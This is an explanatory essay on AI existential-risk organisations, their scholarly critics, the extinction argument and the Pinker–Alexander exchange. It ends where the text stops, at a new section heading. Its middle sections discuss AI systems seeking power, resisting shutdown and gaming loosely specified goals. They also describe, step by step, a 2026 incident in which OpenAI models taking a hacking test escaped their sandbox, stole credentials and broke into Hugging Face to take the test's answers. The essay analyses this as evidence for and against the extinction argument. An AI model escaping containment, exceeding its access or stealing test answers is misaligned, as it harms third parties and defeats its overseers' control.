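# Scientific critics of AI existential-risk organisations and the role of public intellectuals in AI policy

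## The organisations, their critics and how the dispute developed

Existential-risk organisations are institutes, campaigns and funders that exist mainly to study or reduce the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Several of them consider advanced artificial intelligence the most serious such danger and want governments to restrict it. Many academics dispute the argument for that view, the policies based on it, or the organisations' standing. The oldest organisation dates from 2000, but few outsiders paid attention until 2023, when the success of ChatGPT made the future of AI a political subject.

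### The main terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in a 2002 paper. It is a risk whose bad outcome would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This includes extinction, but also disasters that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if humanity later recovered, and some scholars object to the definition for that reason.

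Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. The central fear is of a superintelligent system that is not aligned and pursues goals its makers did not choose.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplies existential-risk organisations with much of their money and staff. Longtermism is the view, common within the movement, that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If a vast number of people could live in the future, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction matters a great deal. People who are not longtermists can also fear extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

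The last term is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Others give a number without a date, or count outcomes short of extinction, so two people's figures often aren't directly comparable.

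### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute, now based in Berkeley, California, was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to what researchers later named alignment. From 2013 to 2018 it worked mainly on mathematical foundations. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into persuading the public and policymakers. MIRI now describes extinction as "the default outcome" and holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether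 until someone has solved alignment.

Two university centres gave the subject an academic home. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. In its closing statement, the institute claims a part in the early growth of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance as fields of thought. This is a self-assessment, but the institute's publications do cover a broad range, including surveys of AI researchers and papers on pandemics, nuclear history and the search for extraterrestrial life. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its statement attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds"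 and gives no further reason.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, is still operating. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. AI is only one of its subjects. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists a research project on extreme risks and the global environment.

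The Future of Life Institute is the most visible campaigning group. Tallinn co-founded it too, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its public face. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, it was still run by volunteers in January 2015. It now has more than 35 full-time staff and, in a note beneath Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though MIRI may be older. The Center for AI Safety, directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, combines technical research, advocacy and "field-building", or drawing people into safety work.

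In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute distributed, making it a funder as well as a campaigning organisation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER over $200,000 by June 2022. These sums are modest compared with what AI companies spend, but they came from a small number of donors.

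### From a research agenda to a proposed ban

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the extinction argument from specialist papers to general readers. Within months, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, on 2–4 January 2015, and it released an open letter on 11 January. The signatories included Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were both advisers to CSER (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015).

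The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was mildly worded, although newspapers treated it as a warning. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", spoke of "potential pitfalls", and never mentioned extinction. The mild wording explains why people with such different views signed it. The signatories included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a leading critic of extinction warnings, and Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage of the risks was maligning the field. The letter is therefore not proof that scientists once agreed about extinction.

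The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for much more. It was published on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and eventually had 31,810 signatories. They wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". AI development in general could continue. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

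The pause letter, which no leading laboratory heeded, gave a mixture of reasons for pausing. It opens with four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two concern existential risk. As evidence of danger, the institute cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had criticised large language models for far more immediate harms. We can therefore infer little about a signatory's p(doom) from a signature on the letter.

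Two months later the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single-sentence statement that people who agreed on little else could sign. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the resulting Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. Its 22 words state that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, and its signatories could not easily have agreed on any of these. A chief executive could also endorse it without promising to slow down.

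By 2025 the organisations' demands had hardened. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capability while keeping access to current, safe applications. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for research ten years earlier, began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. It has collected more than 134,000 signatures so far.

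The dispute then spread to the AI companies' own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories called for tools to slow the automation of AI development, Nolan reports. By then, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that people who build AI believe it could cause human extinction.

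On 20 September, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is widely read among effective altruists, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on the danger from AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his objections in writing. Alexander answered them one by one in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. On 23 November, Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

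### Four things the critics deny

It is tempting to line up everyone in this history on a single scale from alarm to complacency. That hides most of the disagreement. Organisations such as MIRI and the Future of Life Institute need four claims to be true if governments are to do as they ask:

1. The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction is sound.
2. That danger deserves priority over present harms, meaning the damage AI already does through discrimination, surveillance, fraud, labour exploitation and the concentration of power.
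3. It justifies extraordinary policy, such as a moratorium or an international ban.
4. The organisations' methods and funding are fit for the influence they have.

Pinker denies the first and stands by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the thought experiment of an AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. But the subtitle of his open letter describes the dangers of AI as real. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he means bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that act without adequate constraint. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, liability and human control. By the same account, he concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander, who puts the probability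 of extinction at 20 percent, also wants better safety research, but he wants an international agreement to slow down as well.

Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination in AI systems, denies the second. When the Statement on AI Risk appeared, she objected to putting the danger of AI that acts on its own above other dangers, especially when the people doing so had invested billions in the companies concerned. Her complaint about where attention goes and who directs it would keep much of its force even if the chance of extinction were small but real. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true in general, but harder to show for a particular regulator with a fixed budget.

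Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies the third. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that, if so, drastic controls designed for superintelligence would themselves do harm. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Someone with a fairly high p(doom) could also oppose moratoriums, for instance in the belief that a ban would concentrate power or that states would cheat.

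Criticism has also come from inside the field. Luke Kemp has been a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so he presumably thinks extinction is worth studying. In 2021 he and Carla Zoe Cremer argued that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on a techno-utopian view of the future that most people do not share, that its methods are flawed, and that decisions about such risks need far more democratic input.

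The four denials are loosely connected. A critic who thinks the extinction argument is worthless has little reason to give it priority or to support a ban because of it, but a critic can reject the priority or the ban without rejecting the argument. People who reject the argument can also want strong measures for other reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, doubted the technology but still wanted laboratories to stop, and he signed the pause letter, as The Decoder reported at the time. Critics also combine denials. Gebru, with the philosopher Émile Torres, attacks the ideologies she sees behind the organisations as well as their priorities.

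### Scholarly criticism and political attack

Opposition to these organisations also comes from people with money or office at stake. The AI industry finances Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew from a second donation of $25 million to it in 2026, according to links in the notes to Liron Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The same notes link to a May 2026 essay in which the journalist Robert Wright accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Tegmark, Krueger and Senator Bernie Sanders as tools of China. Shapira campaigns on extinction risk and Wright criticises the lobby, so this is one side's account. Even if the charge of serving Chinese interests were true, it would have no bearing on whether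 alignment is hard.

A critic's profession is a poor guide to the kind of criticism they are making. Industry has no single position, since three of its most prominent chief executives signed the Statement on AI Risk. Academics do not always keep to the argument either. Alexander accuses Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker replies that he has never called Alexander names and that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. A better test is whether the criticism gives a reason to change one's mind about one of the four claims. A remark about how researchers live fails this test, but evidence that a funder shaped a research agenda passes, even though it concerns motives, because it affects how far the results can be trusted.

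## The case for treating extinction from AI as a policy priority

The claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction rests on an argument older than any current AI system. Its best-known defenders are Hinton, Bengio, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, along with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook. They agree on most of the steps and differ greatly in how sure they are of the conclusion. The steps are these:

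1. AI will exceed human ability.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably set its goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Competition discourages caution.
5. Humanity could not undo the loss.

If all five hold, somebody will sooner or later build a system that works against human survival, and nobody will get a second attempt.

### Machines that outdo people

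Nothing obvious would hold AI at the human level. One of the main examples in *The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its case, is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started with no knowledge of the game and within three days could outplay any human. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that a company can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. The Go example shows that the best human performance is not a natural limit, but Go has fixed rules and a clear result, so the example doesn't show how quickly AI will master work that depends on slow experiments.

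In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers people who see nothing to worry about. Some of them think AI will never match every human ability. He replies that it doesn't need to. A system as good as the best AI researchers would be enough, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies and set them to building better AI. Others object that language models only predict the next word, or that machines will never be conscious. He regards both objections as distractions, because the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, however it works inside.

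Defenders of treating extinction from AI as a policy priority have shortened their forecasts for smarter-than-human AI. Hinton once expected it in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now says perhaps ten or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). MIRI's researchers would not rule out its arrival in the next year or two.

Many listeners lose patience when they ask how a computer program could kill everyone. Russell told the news agency AFP that an uncontrolled future system might spread new pathogens or trick people into nuclear war, Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports. He stressed that he did not mean today's systems. He also thinks nobody should expect a full list of methods, since chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. MIRI compares the contest to playing Stockfish, the strongest chess program, where a player can be sure of losing without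 foreseeing the moves. The comparison holds only if intelligence also decides the contest in the wider world, rather than materials, laboratory time and physical access.

Some evidence on particular scenarios counts against this case. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards around them. Their scenario for a biological attack had humans in charge, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligent system could design a doomsday virus without far better data. The blog Noahpinion urges readers not to listen to them, because it says experts keep underrating AI in their own fields. That record is a reason to discount the biologists' confidence, but it does not address their point about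 data.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers build a modern AI system by writing a learning algorithm, which adjusts a huge network of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They do not write the system's goals into it. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, compares this process to designing the principle of evolution. The developers understand the learning algorithm but not the system it produces.

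Developers may specify the wrong goal, a failure of "outer alignment", or the system may learn a different goal from the one they specified, a failure of "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with human appetites. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced people who crave sugar and fat. These cravings once led people to good food but now lead many to junk food. A trained system could likewise learn substitutes for its intended goal that work well enough until it has new options.

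Bengio describes the outer alignment problem more precisely, in answer to those who trust companies to build only well-behaved AI. Suppose that developers give a system a main goal *G* and an approximate safety specification *S*, written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach *G* without violating any reading of *S*, there is no problem. If it can't, it will tend to find a reading of *S* that allows *G*, much as lawyers find ways for a client to profit within the letter of the law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

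MIRI argues that testing a system first would not show it to be safe, because good behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance. Hinton does not think the problem is hopeless. In October 2026 he said that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI care about people as a mother cares about her child, but IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for this.

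An AI system's goal can be dangerous without being murderous. In Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, a superintelligence is ordered to make as many paper clips as possible. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes a second example, from his 2014 book, in which a system assigned to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, converts everything within reach into computing hardware. Matter, energy and influence help with nearly every goal, and a system can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. Hinton also expects AI systems to develop subgoals of power and self-preservation, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

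MIRI adds that any AI able to complete long, difficult projects must be tenacious, because such projects keep meeting obstacles, and that it will treat human interference as one more obstacle. This is the most questionable step in the argument, because a system can be tenacious within a task and still stop when its user tells it to. Bengio's version does not depend on this step. He thinks the simplest way for an AI to get a goal of self-preservation is for a human to give it one, perhaps someone who values intelligence above humanity.

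### A race without a second attempt

If developers could all agree to wait, they wouldn't need to solve alignment quickly. Bengio himself says that with perfect coordination, people could avoid every experiment that carried a real risk of uncontrolled AI. The argument therefore has to assume that competition prevents this coordination. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell says that the head of one leading AI company described an arms race that no single firm could leave and only government could stop. Prothom Alo reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate.

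Competition between countries works in the same way. Bengio, who says he prefers democracies to autocracies, accepts that China might gain from Western restraint. But he argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, so China and Western governments both have a selfish interest in preventing one.

Competition evidently discourages caution among AI companies but does not rule it out. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. Noahpinion reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed.

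Humanity has survived other dangerous technologies largely by learning from accidents. MIRI's researchers believe that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because a failed attempt with a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. Humans could also lose control more slowly, without any hostile machine. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes companies, governments and armies handing more and more decisions to AI because human checking is too expensive and their rivals have stopped doing it. People could permanently lose control this way and still be alive, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

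### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

For most of its history the argument rested on thought experiments and laboratory results, but its defenders can now cite an event from July 2026. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the test's answers.

OpenAI (2026) has described how this happened. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, so the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in public products. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face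 might hold the test's solutions, and got into its production database with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. Along the way they took over accounts on other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed.

The incident is good evidence for part of the argument. According to OpenAI, the models were "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". They acquired internet access, storage and other people's passwords without being told to, because these helped them reach that goal, as Bostrom's thought experiments predict. The incident also shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own models in an environment it had built to be highly isolated.

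The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The models hacked because the test prompted them to, and their usual safeguards were off. OpenAI reports no attempt to resist shutdown. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, and its staff stopped it, so on this occasion people did undo the loss. Break-ins of this kind would still happen if the extinction argument were wrong and advanced AI were merely a powerful tool that is hard to confine. The incident should therefore raise anyone's estimate of the danger from poorly contained AI agents a good deal, and their p(doom) by less.

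Some of the defenders' comments go further. Bengio told CTV News that the summer's events show AIs now "have their own goals", against their makers' intentions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the goal, and only the means were unauthorised. His underlying worry still holds, since the paper-clip machine also pursues a goal that somebody gave it. He was more guarded in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, where he described agents that can get through any company's defences as the central threat and the destruction of humanity as "an extreme".

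Hinton compares the break-in to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident that killed nobody, and predicts an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, an unusually near date for a forecast in this field. Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* reports that he means an attack that blacks out the power grid or paralyses the financial system for a week, and that he thinks humanity could recover from it.

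The other recent evidence concerns the speed of progress. In December 2025 Hinton said he had become more worried because AI had improved at reasoning and deceiving people, and that the length of the tasks it could do was doubling about every seven months, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. Amodei cited both the break-in and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. These are reasons to expect AI to exceed human ability soon, but they don't show what such a system would then do.

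### Near-certainty and a serious chance

Yudkowsky and Soares hold every premise with great confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also limits its prediction to superintelligence built with something like present methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could survive by not building it. They are so sure because they expect most possible goals to lead to extinction, so not knowing a system's particular goal does not reassure them.

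In September 2026, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance that AI kills all humans, perhaps within a decade, was above 10 percent. He called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", adding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate and that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Russell gave AFP no figure and thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two.

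Bengio proposes a way to build up an estimate. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written in 2023, asks readers for four probabilities. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. *B* is that, if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal. *C* is that someone will, by mistake or otherwise, instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defences will protect us even then. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

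*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

If *A* has a probability of 50 percent, *B* and *C* 20 percent each, and *D* 80 percent (illustrative numbers, not Bengio's), the risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.2, or 3.6 percent. If *D* falls to 20 percent, the risk rises to 14.4 percent. The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent, and it covers catastrophes short of extinction. Still, a person who finds every step doubtful can end up with a risk of several percent. A risk above 90 percent, like MIRI's figure, requires each of the three factors to exceed 90 percent.

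### Why a small probability is said to suffice

Most people would accept a 3.6 percent chance of rain without an umbrella. Extinction is different because the loss is so large, and a simple calculation makes the point precise. Suppose that a policy costs *C*, extinction would be a loss of *L*, and the policy removes a share *r* of the risk. If the probability of extinction without the policy is *p*, the policy prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. Acting pays when this exceeds the cost, or when

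*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose a policy costs 1 unit, extinction would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and the policy would remove one tenth of the risk. The policy is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. Hinton's estimate is 10 percent, so on these numbers he should favour the policy. So should someone who puts the probability at a fifth of his estimate, or 2 percent.

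The result depends on *r* as much as on *p*, though *p* gets most of the public attention. A policy that removes only one hundredth of the risk is justified only if the probability of extinction is above 10 percent. One that removes a thousandth would not be justified even if extinction were certain. A treaty that states could easily evade might fall into this range. Bengio answers that few companies make the advanced chips that AI training requires, which gives governments something to control. He concedes that controlling chips would fail if somebody found a far cheaper way to train AI.

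Policies can also bring dangers of their own. Bengio accepts that limiting access to advanced AI could reduce freedom, and could leave fewer safe systems to defend against a rogue one. If a policy itself adds a probability *q* of extinction, acting pays only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*rL*) + *q*/*r*. Even a tiny *q* matters, because the formula divides it by *r*:

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Threshold for a policy with no dangers | Threshold if the policy adds a 0.1% risk of extinction |
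|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 100% | never pays |

With *r* at one tenth and an added risk of 1 percent, the threshold is already 11 percent, just above Hinton's figure.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that delay would do much more harm than safety advocates assume. Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, and superintelligence might supply it. Counting only the interests of existing people, Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In terms of the formula, he raises *C* and leaves future generations out of *L*. Bengio has called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Bostrom rejects that comparison and prefers one to risky surgery for a condition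 that will otherwise kill the patient. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position "abhorrent" and was shocked that it came from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom warns in an opening note to the paper's online version that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and other important factors. Bengio would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than gamble everyone's life on finding it sooner.

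A longtermist who counts every future generation has the opposite problem, because *L* becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and any far-fetched danger seems to justify any expense. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists. Bengio replies that his argument does not depend on infinite losses or tiny probabilities, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He grants that such numbers are subjective and cannot be the only basis for policy. His reply answers the comparison with Pascal if the true probability is somewhere near those guesses.

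### The policies that follow

The formula helps explain why people who accept the argument ask for different policies. With the loss at 1,000 and *r* at one tenth, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent should give up as much as 10 for the policy, and someone who puts it at 90 percent should give up as much as 90. The two camps also disagree about *r*. MIRI calls for a halt because its leaders believe that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would remove little of the risk.

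*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, is the fullest programme from the more moderate camp. Its 25 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications at the time dealt with safety. Under their proposals, developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments would prepare to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, to halt their development.

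Much of this programme does not depend on a high p(doom). Bengio and colleagues wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached set levels of capability, and to relax if progress slowed, so that society would bear most of the burden only if the danger approached. They also listed discrimination and surveillance among the harms to address. Bengio argues in his replies that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both want public oversight, and that their quarrel helps the companies that don't want it.

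Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make "if-then" commitments until such laws existed, promising specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic's pledge to halt was one such commitment, and the company withdrew it two years later for the reason the argument predicts.

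## Scientists who reject the extinction argument

Most of the scientists who reject the extinction argument still think AI can do harm. Pinker wants independent oversight and liability for AI companies, and Marcus signed the pause letter. Some of their objections concern how capable AI can become, and how quickly. Others concern what goals a very capable system would have, how well people could control it, and whether it could kill everyone. Progress since 2022 has made several of the objections about capability outdated. It has not refuted the others, which a person can hold while accepting that machines will outdo people at nearly everything.

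Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, as Mounk notes in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Kaplan can't rule out extinction by AI, but he thinks it is no more worth worrying about than aliens landing tomorrow.

### The challenge and the refusal

The fullest recent version of the dispute began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. Six days later Pinker replied that he would "delope", as a duellist does by deliberately firing into the ground. He wrote that a formal debate with an audience vote reduces a complicated matter to two sides, rewards clever put-downs and depends on who happens to be in the hall. He had done only one, with the science writer Matt Ridley against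 Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. His side won, but by his account nobody found it edifying. He added that if bets were valuable, people should bet on predictions that somebody could check.

In his reply, Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. He had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's own sentences aloud on a stage and watch him defend them. He had once been more detached. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, Alexander calls Pinker a black box that occasionally produces ideas, and tells readers who have lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect is beside the point.

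Pinker was right about the format, and Alexander more or less agreed. Writing also suited Alexander, because his most damaging material was Pinker's old forecasts, which readers can compare with what happened.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker's open letter lists four arguments, of which the one about intelligence is the oldest. He argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to a machine that knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocks the idea of intelligence as power as belief in a miraculous elixir.

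Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reaches a similar position from cognitive science. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes fallacies that have misled AI researchers since the 1950s. Researchers have mistaken success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, which she compares to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. They have assumed that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines too, although computers mastered chess long before they could clear a table. They have also named parts of their programs with words such as "understand" and "goal", and then taken those names literally. Mitchell thinks human intelligence depends on bodies, emotions and a common sense that people acquire by living in the world, so nobody can simply separate it from these and increase it.

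Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect this at any particular level, such as just below human intelligence. He also grants that AI is currently "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others. If all its abilities keep improving, he argues, even the weakest will eventually exceed ours.

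His main evidence is statistical. When psychologists give people a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a single number for each person, known as *g*, predicts a good part of the results. Pinker has himself written about this finding with approval. Researchers have since reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. And Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, whom Alexander cites, found one among AI models: a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in their scores on benchmarks from grammar and trivia to software engineering. Roughly, model *i*'s score on test *j* is

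*a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) × *g*(*i*) + an error,

where *a* and *b* describe the test and *g* describes the model. Anyone who knows how well a model translates can therefore make a decent guess at how well it programs.

The factor behind the 80 percent figure does not show that AI models contain a single substance called intelligence, so Pinker can still call intelligence a mechanism. The models differ enormously in size and training, and all the abilities that improve with more training will rise together. Similarly, if children aged four to sixteen were tested on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, age would explain most of the differences in their scores, but this would not show that reading and jumping draw on the same ability.

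But Alexander doesn't need the substance. Age is an excellent guide to how well a child will read and jump in two years, and the AI factor is likewise a good reason to expect the next model to be better at nearly everything researchers now test. However, the factor is no guide to abilities that nobody has measured, or to how far any ability can improve.

Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody proof by Garfinkel and colleagues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, so a quality with many dimensions can support comparisons. The ship also partly illustrates Pinker's concern, since its size does not help it through a doorway. The extinction argument depends on whether AI will surpass people at the particular skills a takeover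 would require, such as hacking, persuasion, planning and biology. AI could do so even if its abilities remained uneven.

### What the sceptics expected of language models

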